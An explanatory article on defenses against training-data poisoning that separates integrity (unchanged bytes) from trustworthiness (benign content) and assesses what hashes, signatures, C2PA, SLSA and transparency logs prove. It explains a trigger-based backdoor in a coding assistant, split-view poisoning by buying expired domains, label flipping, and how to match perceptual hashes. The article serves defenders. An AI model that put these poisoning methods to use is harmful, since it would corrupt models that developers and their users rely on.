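# Integrity versus trustworthiness in defenses against training-data poisoning

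## What do integrity and trustworthiness mean for training data?

Machine-learning models learn their behavior from examples, and developers gather many of those examples from web pages that strangers wrote. Data poisoning means placing material in training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. Integrity is the guarantee that data has not changed since a stated moment. Trustworthiness is the guarantee that data is benign, meaning that nobody made it to cause harmful behavior in a model trained on it. Security engineers have well-tested tools for checking that a file has not changed since somebody approved it, but this check doesn't establish that the file was harmless when that person approved it.

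Suppose an attacker publishes several hundred programming tutorials. Most of the code is sound, but wherever the name of one obscure software project appears, the login routine beneath it accepts any password. A coding assistant trained on these tutorials may write correct login routines for nearly all users but produce the broken one when a user mentions the project. The planted behavior is a backdoor, and the project's name is its trigger. Ordinary testing is unlikely to expose the backdoor because it appears only when a tester types the project's name.

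Poisoning does not always need a trigger. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) replaced some images in their own copy of a training set and often got the resulting model to misclassify a picture they had chosen. All such attacks require control over some of the data. The glossary entry *data poisoning*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the attack as one in which "an adversary controls part of the training data". The definition does not require the adversary to alter anything. Someone who writes a malicious page and never changes it controls part of the training data just as fully as someone who breaks into a server and rewrites another person's page.

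### From web page to training run

An author writes a web page, and a host, who runs the server and holds the domain name, serves it to visitors. Domain names are leased for short periods, so a new host can take over an old address when the previous holder stops paying. A crawler, which is a program that visits addresses and copies what it finds, collects the page along with many others. A curator, who may be a person or an organization, assembles the dataset and publishes it, often with captions or labels. A downloader then fetches the dataset, usually with software that a third party maintains, and the training run comes last. One organization may do several of these jobs, and a laboratory that crawls the web for itself does nearly all of them except writing the pages.

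Curators publish datasets in two main forms. An index dataset is a list of web addresses whose contents each user downloads later. LAION-5B, for instance, pairs the addresses of five billion images with captions but does not contain the images, which would fill several hundred terabytes. Carlini and colleagues attribute this arrangement to storage costs, privacy and copyright. The other form is a snapshot, a stored copy of web content from one moment. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its articles, and Common Crawl publishes very large snapshots of the wider web.

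An index fixes the addresses and captions, but the owner of each address can later replace the image. A snapshot fixes the content itself, including any errors or malicious material on the page at the time of the crawl.

Any check on the data takes its meaning from its place among four events:

1. The author writes the page.
2. Somebody computes the reference hash. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes, and the time of computing it is the reference moment.
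3. The downloader fetches a copy of the data.
4. The developer trains a model on that copy.

For an index dataset, the natural reference moment is when the curator visits the address, and the fetch is when each user visits it, perhaps years later. For a snapshot, the curator first copies the page and hashes the stored copy, and the fetch is when a user downloads that copy instead of visiting the live page.

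These gaps can be long even when everyone works promptly. COYO-700M, an index of some 700 million images, took nearly a year to assemble, so the curators made their earliest visits many months before anyone outside could use the list. A snapshot of English Wikipedia takes nearly a day to produce, so by the time anyone can hash the finished file, the text of some articles is hours older than that of others. The gap between writing and reference has no upper limit, since a page may be on the web for ten years before a curator finds it.

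### The two guarantees, stated precisely

Integrity is the guarantee that the bytes a downloader later fetches, *x′*, are identical to the bytes at the reference moment, *x*. The downloader can test this without a copy of *x*. Under the scheme that Carlini and colleagues propose for index datasets, the curator publishes the hash *H*(*x*), and the downloader computes *H*(*x′*) and discards the item if the hashes differ.

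Integrity means that the data's bytes match the bytes at a reference moment. It does not depend on what the bytes mean or on anything that happened before that moment. Carlini and colleagues therefore specify that the curator should take the hash from data obtained "prior to any attack". Comparing hashes cannot show whether this condition was met, because it concerns the page's history before the hash was taken.

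An attacker's purpose leaves no reliable mark in the data itself, so the practical way to define trustworthiness is by the data's effect on the model. Let *D* be the rest of the corpus and *A* the training method, including any filtering beforehand. Then *x* is trustworthy for that run if training on *x* together with *D*, using *A*, does not produce a model that serves an attacker. Changing *D* or *A* can change whether *x* is trustworthy, even if *x* itself stays identical.

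One of the tutorials among millions of sound login routines may teach the model nothing, but several hundred may install the backdoor, even though the first tutorial has not changed. For the same reason, dilution can help the defender. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, provided that there are few of them. The US National Security Agency issued this guidance jointly with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

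Whether training data can be trusted also depends on how it is used. For example, a developer might accept an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many sites instead of one. Carlini and colleagues raise this possibility for general web crawls and add that any such defense requires knowing how the content is used in training. A curator who publishes a dataset for others to use doesn't know this, and so can confirm that the data is unchanged but can hardly guarantee how it will affect a model trained on it.

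Either guarantee can hold without the other. If a site owner resizes a photograph, *H*(*x′*) no longer matches *H*(*x*), but the change harms nobody. The attacker's tutorials satisfy integrity if a curator hashes them a week after publication and a downloader fetches them intact a year later.

Trustworthiness is also different from accuracy. The web is full of mistakes, and large models tolerate a great deal of random noise in their training data, as Carlini and colleagues point out, but a minuscule amount of noise designed by an adversary can introduce targeted errors. A page of wrong dates may be benign, and an attacker could poison a model using only true sentences, by choosing and arranging them so that the model learns a particular association.

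### Why one word came to cover both

"Integrity" has had more than one meaning in computer security for about fifty years. Kenneth Biba gave an early and influential account of it in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a study for the US Air Force. He began with two dictionary definitions, an unimpaired condition and adherence to a code of values, and concluded that a person of integrity behaves consistently with some standard, whether or not that standard is a good one. In his account, a computer subsystem has integrity if one can trust it to follow a well-defined code of behavior. Biba assumed that some outside agency had already determined that the subsystem behaved properly, and he focused on how to stop anyone from corrupting it afterwards.

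So far this is integrity in the narrow sense, protection of a starting point whose soundness somebody else has settled. The policies Biba then designed, however, work by ranking things according to trust and importance. He gave an integrity level to every subject (roughly, a running program) and every object (a file or other store of data). A subject's level depends on the trustworthiness of the person it acts for. An object's level depends on how much damage its sabotage could do to national security. In one of his policies, the low-water mark, a subject *s* that reads an object *o* drops to the lower of their two levels:

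*il′*(*s*) = min(*il*(*s*), *il*(*o*))

Here *il* is the subject's level before the read and *il′* is its level after. The subject may then modify only objects at or below its new level. Biba proved that this prevents any chain of reads and writes from moving information into an object that ranks higher than the one it started from.

Under this rule, a web crawler that read a single page of the lowest rank would drop to that rank itself, and so would every dataset it was still allowed to write. Biba found the policy's behavior in practice "rather disagreeable" even for the computers of 1977. He did have the right threat in mind, since his examples of indirect attacks, in which a victim is harmed by using something a malicious party prepared, include poisoned food. But people outside the system have to assign his levels, and his formulas don't help them decide which level a page deserves.

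In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson, writing about commercial data processing, distinguished the internal consistency of data from its agreement with the outside world. A ledger can balance and still list goods that are not in the warehouse. *On Five Definitions of Data Integrity* (Sandhu, 1993) summarizes the safeguards in their model. Users may change data only through approved procedures, a division of duties makes misconduct by authorized users harder, and "integrity verification procedures" test whether the records correspond to external reality. An auditor can check the ledger by counting the goods. Checking the facts on a web page is also useful, but the auditor has nothing comparable to inspect to establish that the page will be harmless to a model that has not yet been trained.

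By the end of the 1980s the disagreement was open. NIST sponsored a workshop in January 1989 to find a consensus definition of integrity, and the participants did not reach one. Sandhu later put five competing definitions in order, from the most general to the most restrictive, without calling any of them wrong:

- Data meets the quality that its users expect of it.
- Safeguards exist against improper modification.
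- Safeguards exist against unauthorized modification.
- Information does not flow from low-integrity objects to high-integrity ones, as in Biba's model.
- Data does not change, or at least any change is detectable.

A page that was poisonous from the start passes the test of not having changed but fails the test of expected quality, at least for a user who expects harmless training data. Sandhu distinguished improper modification from unauthorized modification. He argued that people acting within their authority can do improper things, and that definitions that mention only authorization leave those cases out. His argument applies to web pages because the owner of a page has full authority over what it contains.

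Internet engineers eventually adopted a stricter vocabulary. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines data integrity as the property that data has not been changed, destroyed or lost without authorization or by accident. It lists separate terms for the correctness of the information that the data represents ("correctness integrity") and the trustworthiness of the data's source ("source integrity"). Shirey warned writers not to use "correctness integrity" without defining it, because the term was neither well known nor precise. The three terms still leave a gap for training data, because an accurate page from a reputable source may contain something an attacker put there for a model to learn.

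The looser usage survived alongside his. NIST's online glossary lists many definitions of integrity from different documents, including the prevention of unauthorized modification and, for navigation services, a measure of the trust one can place in the correctness of the information supplied. Machine-learning security has added another meaning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, lists data poisoning and backdoor poisoning under "integrity violations". Integrity here means that the AI system behaves as its developers intended. An attacker can violate it with files that match their hashes exactly, so an engineer who responds to the heading by adding checksums may be solving a different problem.

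A footnote in the 2025 joint guidance defines data integrity in both the broad and the narrow sense. The agencies took the definition from *The Intelligence Community Data Management Lexicon* (2022), a list of approved terms from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). In the broad part, integrity is "the degree to which data can be trusted" because of its provenance (the record of where it came from and what was done to it), its pedigree and lineage, and its conformance with business rules. In the narrow part, which covers data in movement, integrity is the degree to which the data has "verifiably not been changed unexpectedly". Even the broad part does not mention whether anyone meant harm.

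The introduction to the NSA guidance lists freedom from tampering and freedom from malicious content as separate requirements for data. The footnote, however, is attached to a recommendation to use checksums and cryptographic hashes, which can show only that the data did not change.

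## What do hashes, signatures and provenance records prove?

Signatures, encrypted connections, provenance records and public logs add information that a hash lacks about who handled the data and when. Nearly all of them use hashes internally.

### Hashes and Merkle trees

SHA-256, the usual hash function for this purpose, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit hash. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash, in a pattern nobody knows how to predict. Different files with the same hash must exist, because there are far more possible files than hashes. But nobody has published a much faster way to find a file with a given hash than trying one file after another, which takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. A network of computers trying a billion billion files per second since the beginning of the universe would have got through about 2¹¹⁸ by now.

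An attacker who can choose both files has an easier task. The attacker shows the curator a harmless file and later substitutes a poisoned one with the same hash. Any matching pair will do, so finding one for SHA-256 takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, for the same reason that two people in a small group often share a birthday. That is still out of reach, but researchers have been able to produce matching pairs for MD5, an older hash function, since 2004. Stokes, England and Kane (2021), in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, observe that training data rarely comes with more than an MD5 hash on a website. An intruder who can replace the file on that website can often replace the hash too.

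One hash for a whole dataset forces a user to download everything before checking anything. A Merkle tree avoids this. The curator hashes each document, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash, the root, remains. To prove that a document belongs to the dataset, the curator supplies the other hash in each pair on the path from the document to the root. The verifier hashes the document, combines the result with each supplied hash in turn, and checks that the final value equals the root. For a billion documents, the proof consists of about 30 hashes (log₂(10⁹) ≈ 29.9), or less than a kilobyte. A false proof would require two different inputs with the same hash somewhere along the path.

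An ordinary Merkle tree gives no short proof that a document is absent, but a curator who sorts the documents before building the tree can prove it by showing the two neighboring documents that the missing one would fall between. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper by Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), leaves open whether a provenance record should contain only a dataset's name or commit to every example in it. The more detailed record could show whether a specific example was used in training, but it would be larger and take more work to produce.

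### Signatures and encrypted connections

A digital signature ties a hash to a key. The signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Signing software hashes the file and combines the hash with the secret key to produce the signature, which anyone can check with the public key. The verifier also needs to know whose key it is, so a certificate authority, an organization that checks identities, signs a certificate linking the key to a name. The signature doesn't reliably show when the file was signed. Stokes and colleagues point out that the time comes either from the signer's clock, which an attacker can set, or from a trusted timestamping service.

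Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind "https" web addresses, uses signatures to protect a connection. When a crawler visits a site, the server presents a certificate for its domain name and signs part of the opening exchange to show that it holds the matching secret key. The crawler and the server then agree on temporary shared keys, which they use to encrypt each block of data and attach a code that reveals any alteration in transit.

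Certificate authorities issue ordinary web certificates to whoever controls the domain, so someone who buys an expired domain can get a valid certificate within minutes. A crawler's recording of a TLS connection also can't prove to a third party what the server sent, because the crawler and the server hold the same temporary keys and the crawler could have produced the recording itself.

Signatures and TLS depend on mathematical problems being hard, and in December 2026 some of those problems came into doubt. Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI, reported that researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models, but the statement named no algorithm. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the US government's advice that the 256-bit elliptic curves behind many signatures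 and certificates are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified the alternatives that Valsorda treats as evidence. Google's Chrome will stop trusting certificate authority keys on one of these curves, P-256, on March 15, 2027, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026).

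If Valsorda is right, an attacker with enough computing power could sign poisoned data in a reputable curator's name. The examples of doubtful algorithms he quotes from the advisory are all public-key methods, not hash functions. This is only weak evidence that SHA-256 is unaffected, because neither the advisory's list nor the companies' statement confirms that it is safe.

### Provenance records

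The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for content credentials, which attach a signed history to a photograph, video or other file. The coalition brought together two efforts that Stokes and colleagues describe. The Content Authenticity Initiative followed images from the camera through editing software, and Project Origin, an alliance of the BBC, CBC, Microsoft and The New York Times, protected media from publication to display. Under the standard, a camera or editing program writes a list of statements about the file, such as when and how it was made, adds a hash of the content, and signs the result. But a camera can correctly sign a photograph of a screen showing a fabricated image. Because anyone can strip the credentials from a file, their absence also proves little.

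Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a standard for recording how software was built. The build platform records the inputs, tools and steps, and signs the record. In a 2023 post on its security blog, Google proposed treating a training run as a build and the training data as one of its inputs. Because such a record is of little use if the people it describes can rewrite it, the higher SLSA levels require the software that writes it to run where the person who starts the build cannot control it. Chaudhuri and colleagues explain that this is difficult for AI because training takes a long time, needs special hardware, and often allows engineers to feed new data into a run that has already begun.

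Provenance records for datasets are less developed. Chaudhuri and colleagues state that data provenance currently "does not convey the supply chain integrity of data". A record that lists sources but contains no signed hashes can remain accurate even if someone changes the data it describes. They were investigating signatures for datasets, which would reveal tampering "after signing". Even without signatures, provenance helps after an attack is discovered, because engineers can look up which models used the bad source and retrain them.

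Model signing applies the same methods to the finished model. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, a site for sharing models and datasets, that signed each model during upload. Kaggle confirmed the uploader's identity to Sigstore, a free signing service. Sigstore issued a short-lived certificate, so the uploader had no long-lived secret key to guard. Kaggle then signed the model and stored the signature beside it, and a public log recorded the event.

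OpenSSF concludes that users know nobody has tampered with the models they download. But a signature can only reveal tampering that happens after signing, and in this design Kaggle signed the models. An intruder who controlled Kaggle's upload system could replace a model before Kaggle signed it. Chaudhuri and colleagues therefore favor signing as early as possible, even during training, and advise users to verify signatures themselves in case the site has been compromised.

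Model signing helps against impostors. In a demonstration called PoisonGPT, researchers altered a popular model to spread misinformation and uploaded it under a legitimate-looking name. Google notes that with signing, such a model would either fail verification or lead investigators back to the uploader. But a user who overlooked the slightly wrong name would still see a valid signature.

### Public logs

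A curator can sign two versions of a dataset, then send the clean one to most customers and a poisoned one to a single laboratory, and both signatures will be valid. A transparency log is a public list that its operator can add entries to, but nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. The operator keeps the entries in a Merkle tree and regularly signs the latest root. Anyone can then ask for a short proof that an entry is in the log, and another that the current log still contains every entry from an earlier version in the same order.

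If the curator logs one hash for each release, a laboratory given a different version can see that its copy doesn't match the logged hash. The curator could log both versions, but anyone reading the log would find two entries for the same release. A dishonest log operator might show different logs to different people, so independent monitors compare the signed roots they receive.

For each mechanism, the table shows exactly what a successful check proves, beside the claim readers are most likely to confuse with it.

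| Mechanism | What a successful check proves | What it does not prove | Who must be honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 hash | These are the bytes from which somebody computed this hash. | The bytes came from a particular source. | Whoever supplies the reference hash |
| Merkle tree | This document is one of those under this root. | A developer trained on this document. | Whoever supplies the root |
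| Digital signature | Someone with this secret key approved these bytes. | The signer examined what the bytes would do. | The key holder and the certificate authority |
| TLS | A server with a valid certificate for this domain sent these bytes to this visitor, and nobody altered them on the way. | The server sends the same bytes to everyone. | The certificate authority and whoever holds the server's key; for third parties, also the visitor |
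| C2PA credentials | The signer made these statements about this file, which has not changed since. | The statements are true. | The signer, such as a camera maker or publisher |
| SLSA record | This platform recorded these inputs and steps for this product. | The inputs were harmless. | The operator of the build platform |
| OpenSSF model signing | This is the model that somebody signed under this identity. | The model has no backdoor. | The signer, the site that vouches for the identity, and the signing service |
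| Transparency log | This entry is in the log, and everyone checking the same root can find it. | Every user received the dataset that the entry describes. | The log operator, or monitors who compare roots |

A Merkle tree and a log together support the claim that several users received the same dataset, but only if each user checks their download against the logged root.

### One page through four steps

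Suppose a curator's crawler visits one of the attacker's programming tutorials, with its broken login routine, at noon.

1. The crawler fetches the page over TLS. It knows that a server with a valid certificate for the domain sent these bytes. A verifier elsewhere knows nothing yet, because the crawler cannot pass on proof of what it received.
2. The curator hashes the stored page. A verifier who obtains the page and the hash by separate routes can confirm that they match. The curator, or an intruder on the curator's servers, could still have edited the page before hashing it.
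3. The curator signs a statement containing the address, the time and the hash. The verifier now knows that someone with the curator's key stands behind the statement, but takes the address and the time on the curator's word.
4. The curator enters the signed statement in a public log at five past noon. If the log's clock is right, the verifier knows that the statement existed by then. Other people who consult the log will find the same hash, so the curator cannot quietly swap the page later and backdate the replacement.

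The verifier can now detect whether the curator substitutes a different version of the page, and knows which domain the curator named as its source. The version everyone agrees on contains the broken login routine, because the routine was on the page before noon.

### Two proposals to stop poisoning by authentication

Stokes and colleagues at Microsoft Research present VAMP as a way to prevent poisoning. It adapts an earlier system for authenticating news images and video. The dataset's creator writes a manifest, a file that describes the dataset and contains hashes of its data and labels, computed with SHA-2 (the family that includes SHA-256). The creator signs the manifest under a certificate and can also enter it in a shared ledger, which preserves the order of publication. Before training, the model's developer checks the signatures and hashes of the data and the training software. The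 developer then writes a manifest for the finished model that links to the manifests of everything used to make it. For large datasets, VAMP can hash each batch separately so the developer can check the data during training.

Stokes and colleagues consider insiders who alter a dataset and outsiders who intercept it on the network. VAMP would detect changes made by an interceptor, a tampered copy on a download site, labels that an insider edits after the creator has signed them, and a model modified after signing. It would not detect labels that an insider edits before signing, changes by an insider who can use the creator's key, or poison that the creator unknowingly collected from the web. Stokes and colleagues assume that the certificate authorities, the hash functions and VAMP's own servers are secure, and their design treats a dataset as sound when its creator signs it.

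The VAMP paper argues for hashing partly on the grounds that statistical methods for detecting poison both flag clean data and miss poisoned data. A hash comparison hardly ever errs, but it checks whether data has changed since it was hashed, so its reliability doesn't carry over to detecting poison. The paper reports no test of VAMP against a poisoning attack. Its abstract presents VAMP as a way to prevent data poisoning in general, while its conclusion claims only to "mitigate one class of data poisoning attacks", and the design supports the narrower claim.

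*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) measures an attack before proposing a defense. The attack targets a model that classifies vehicles by sound, using a dataset of about 9,600 recordings from intersections in Melbourne. Dahme relabeled 48 truck recordings as cars, which is 0.5% of the dataset but about a quarter of the trucks used for training. Averaged over three training runs, the model then classified 95.7% of unseen truck recordings as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. In a second version, Dahme also added a small white square to the poisoned recordings' spectrograms, the images of sound from which the model learns. The square was meant to trigger the misclassification, but the model mistook trucks for cars just as often without it.

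Dahme explains the steady accuracy with a bound. If an attack affects only one class, and that class makes up a fraction *β* of the data, overall accuracy can fall by at most *β*. Trucks are about 3% of the recordings. The bound is correct, but it doesn't fully explain the result. If the clean model had recognized most trucks, misclassifying nearly all of them should have lowered accuracy by about two and a half percentage points, yet the reported accuracy did not change. The clean model may already have been poor at recognizing trucks. Cars make up 84.4% of the recordings, so a model that labeled every recording "car" would score almost as well.

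In the proposed defense, every stage of the pipeline signs its output before the next stage uses it. Once the labels and spectrograms exist, the developer builds a Merkle tree over the dataset. The leaf for recording *i* is

*ℓᵢ* = SHA-256(*idᵢ* ‖ *yᵢ* ‖ *hᵢ*ʷᵃᵛ ‖ *hᵢ*ᶠᵉᵃᵗ)

where *id* is the recording's identifier, *y* is its label, the two *h* terms are hashes of the sound file and the spectrogram, and ‖ means joining the items end to end. Changing a single label changes its leaf and therefore the root. The training program recomputes the root and stops if it differs from the signed one.

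Dahme signs the root with ML-DSA-65, a NIST-standardized scheme designed to resist quantum computers, because an attacker could save signed records today and forge new ones years later, once a quantum computer can break older signatures. Valsorda has since recommended moving to ML-DSA because of the newly reported weaknesses, which Anthropic and OpenAI say do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

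This defense would stop anyone who changes labels, sound files or spectrograms after the developer builds the tree. Signatures at earlier stages would also expose changes made between stages. But Dahme's list of possible attackers includes a compromised annotation vendor, a contractor who supplies the labels. If that vendor labels 48 trucks as cars in the original delivery, the vendor's signature is valid, the tree contains the false labels, and the root matches the expected value during training. The signature would help identify the vendor afterwards, but only if someone noticed the false labels.

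Dahme concludes that cryptographic checks of this kind are the only reliable defenses against both attacks. Yet in the paper's comparison of controls, Dahme credits a much simpler measure, reporting accuracy separately for each type of vehicle, with catching the relabeling attack. With correctly labeled test recordings, that measure could reveal the failure on trucks even if the vendor had supplied the false labels before anyone computed a hash.

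## Which poisoning attacks do integrity checks stop?

An integrity check stops a poisoning attack if the attacker changes the data after the reference is recorded and somebody compares the data with the reference before training. This covers attackers who tamper with files on a network or in storage, or who take over web addresses listed in a dataset. It does not cover someone who slips a malicious edit into a page just before the curator copies it.

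### Tampering in transit and in storage

If a developer downloads a dataset over an unencrypted connection, anyone who controls a router along the way can swap a file for a poisoned version. Either TLS or a hash that reached the developer by another route would reveal the swap.

TLS protects data only while it travels, but files may then sit on a disk for years. *Trainwreck* (2023) presents an attack that alters stored training images to make an image classifier less accurate. The changes are hard for a person to see in individual images, and if the attacker keeps the loss of accuracy moderate, engineers may blame the model's design or the quality of the data. The recommended defense is to keep a clean master copy, record the SHA-256 hashes of its files, and compare the training files with those hashes. Altering even one pixel changes the hash, so this check detects changes that a person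 would miss.

MD5's known weakness lets an attacker create two files with the same hash, but not match the hash of a file somebody else made. *Trainwreck* therefore overstates the danger when it advises against MD5 because an attacker might easily add bytes to a poisoned file until its hash matches the original's. SonoCorpus, the collection of ultrasound images behind *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* (2026), includes a list of MD5 hashes so that users can detect corrupted files and confirm that their copies are identical. The hashes are adequate for this, and they would also reveal an intruder's changes to another person's images. They might not reveal a swap by a contributor who had prepared a harmless image and a poisoned one with the same hash.

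The hashes also have to cover everything that shapes the training run. The attacker Dahme describes can edit label files, the lists that divide recordings between training and testing, or the program that turns sounds into spectrograms. A developer who hashed only the sound files would miss these changes. Some curators publish hashes only when asked. The team behind RedPajama, a large text dataset, supplied hashes of its files after a user requested them in *Data Integrity Checksums*, a discussion thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

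### Split-view poisoning

An attacker can poison an index dataset without breaking into any system. In split-view poisoning, the attacker changes what a listed web address serves after the curator has seen it and before users download it. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could do this by buying expired domains and serving new images from the old addresses. TLS doesn't prevent this, since the researchers obtained valid certificates for every domain they bought. The attacker doesn't need to know when anyone will download the dataset, because every later download will fetch the new images. The captions don't change, because they come from the index.

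Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain name in ten image datasets, once in May 2022 and again in August, each time from two data centers. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and as buyable if a domain registrar also offered it for sale. They then ranked the domains by images per dollar to calculate how much of each dataset an attacker could control for $1,000. The table gives their results for six of the datasets, and its last two columns are lower bounds.

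| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
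| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but a new dataset can be vulnerable too. The researchers checked COYO-700M on the day of its release and found that $1,000 would buy control of 0.1% of its images, because some domains had expired during the year the curators spent collecting it. At July 2023 prices, less than $60 a year would buy control of 0.01% of any of the ten datasets, which is about 40,000 images for LAION-400M and about 75,000 for COYO-700M.

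An attacker gains nothing from these domains if everyone already has a copy of the dataset. To see whether people were still downloading the datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each one, the three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random, and logged requests for a year. Their server answered every image request with an error, so nobody received altered data. Because many of the roughly 15 million monthly requests came from ordinary crawlers, the researchers counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains, including at least one from each domain. At least half of the visitor's requests also had to be for images in the dataset.

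By this count, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. Most of these visitors requested the images in the index's random order, so they were very likely downloading the dataset. About three-quarters of the traffic appeared to come from one free program, img2dataset. The largest datasets had relatively few complete downloads because users more often download subsets.

### Does replacing the images change the model?

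Earlier research had changed both images and captions to poison models that learn to match the two, using datasets of about three million images. Carlini and colleagues tested whether changing only the images would work on a dataset more than 100 times larger. They trained one of these models, CLIP, on a private copy of LAION-400M.

For the word "apple", they found 1,000 images on buyable domains whose captions already included the word. They replaced all 1,000 with the same unrelated picture, so the training data paired that picture with 1,000 captions mentioning apples. They did the same for ten pictures and ten words at once, choosing domains that would cost no more than $1,000 in total. The trained model assigned six of the ten pictures to the attacker's chosen category. Each set of 1,000 images made up about one in 400,000 images in the dataset.

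They also paired ten harmless pictures with captions that the index marked as unsafe. The safety filter that comes with the image generator Stable Diffusion then flagged nine of the ten as unsuitable.

These rates are rough because they come from ten pictures per attack and a single training run. The poison was also crude. Removing duplicate images after downloading would have left one copy of each picture instead of 1,000, although an attacker could evade a search for exact duplicates by altering a few pixels in each copy. Even so, the experiment shows that an attacker who controls only the images can steer a model with a tiny share of the data. For LAION-400M, $60 buys control of about forty times as many images as the researchers used for each picture, though not all would have suitable captions.

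Carlini and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had carried out such an attack. They searched for domains that had changed owners and were serving different images. In Conceptual Captions 3M, they found one such domain among those hosting more than ten images, now owned by a reseller whose server returned an advertisement for every image. In LAION-400M, they checked a few thousand domains and found nothing malicious. They did find many innocent changes. Five months after LAION-400M's release, about 175 million of its images no longer closely matched the originals.

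### The hash defense and its cost

The hash defense stops split-view poisoning because a replaced image no longer matches the hash the curator published. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the curators, six datasets added SHA-256 hashes of their images: Conceptual Captions 3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an option to img2dataset that checks each image against its hash during download.

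A curator who takes a year to assemble an index should hash each image on the first visit, because a hash computed at release would also protect anything an attacker had substituted in the meantime. It may be too late to do this properly for older datasets, because hashes from a later download would protect whatever the addresses were serving by then. When Carlini and colleagues looked for past attacks on LAION-400M, they had only numerical summaries of the original images to compare with.

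Strict checking also discards a lot of harmless data. Website owners resize, crop and re-encode their pictures, and each of these changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues compared the original 2018 files of Conceptual Captions 3M with a new download from 2023. Of the 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A user who enforced the hashes would lose the other 1.8 million. By comparison, an attacker with $1,000 could have bought control of about 2,600 images in this dataset.

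A developer who expects no attack therefore has a good reason to leave the check off. LAION's curators made their hashes optional, and Carlini and colleagues explain that "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one". Storing the images would remove the dilemma, but copyright, privacy and cost usually prevent this. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) avoids the copyright problem by including only public-domain images. Its curators keep copies because other people can change links on the open web.

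### Why perceptual hashes do not solve the problem

A perceptual hash is a fingerprint of how an image looks. Resizing or re-encoding an image changes its perceptual hash little or not at all, while a different image usually has a very different one. The COYO-700M index comes with perceptual hashes, which a downloader could use to keep many of the images that a cryptographic hash check would reject.

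A perceptual hash has to give the same value to many different files, and an attacker needs only one of them to be poisoned. The attacker can start with a poisoned picture and repeatedly make small changes to its pixels until its hash matches the one published in the index. The picture still looks much as it did at the start. Because the index publishes the hash, the attacker can do all of this in private.

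*Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) describes the same technique applied to systems that scan people's phones for known illegal images. The attacker slightly alters an illegal image so that its hash takes a chosen value, then submits the image to the organization that keeps the database. The technique is especially effective against hash functions based on neural networks, such as NeuralHash, because the attacker can calculate which pixel changes will move the hash toward the chosen value. PDQ, a more conventional perceptual hash, includes steps that prevent this calculation, but an attacker can estimate which changes to make by trying many small ones.

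For this reason, Carlini and colleagues conclude that switching to perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent their attack. Such hashes would still catch a careless attacker, but not one who knew about the check and prepared for it. In the training test, the replacement pictures were unrelated to the originals and the researchers did not try to match perceptual hashes, so a perceptual-hash check would probably have rejected nearly all of them.

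### Hashes that protect nothing

A hash can only detect changes to the data it was computed from. LAION-5B's curators released a version of the index with a hash for each entry, but Carlini and colleagues point out that the curators computed each hash from the text of the image's URL and caption. Someone who buys the domain and replaces the image changes neither the URL nor the caption, so the hash still matches.

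PubFig and FaceScrub, two collections of celebrity photographs, were published with hashes of the images but no official download program, so users relied on scripts that other people had written. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular scripts for each dataset and found that only one per dataset checked the hashes. The FaceScrub script did so by default, while PubFig users had to run a separate program afterwards.

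Reviewers at a security conference objected that the paper's attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues agreed, but replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked this protection. They added that three more datasets had appeared without hashes since they first released the paper. One exception is CommonPool, an index of 12.8 billion images introduced in *DataComp* (2023), which includes a SHA-256 hash for each image as a "Safeguard for data poisoning". CommonPool's download settings also blur faces automatically, which changes the files, so the hashes must be checked before the blurring.

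### Have datasets changed by 2026?

Curators still publish indexes of web content that can change. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) notes that users of CommonPool must fetch its images from the web. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) describes the same arrangement for web-scraped image datasets in general.

According to its documentation, the download tool img2dataset computes a SHA-256 hash of every image by default and stores it with the download, but it compares that hash with the curator's only if the user turns on a separate setting. With the setting off, the user gets an accurate hash of whatever the server sent, even if the image is poisoned.

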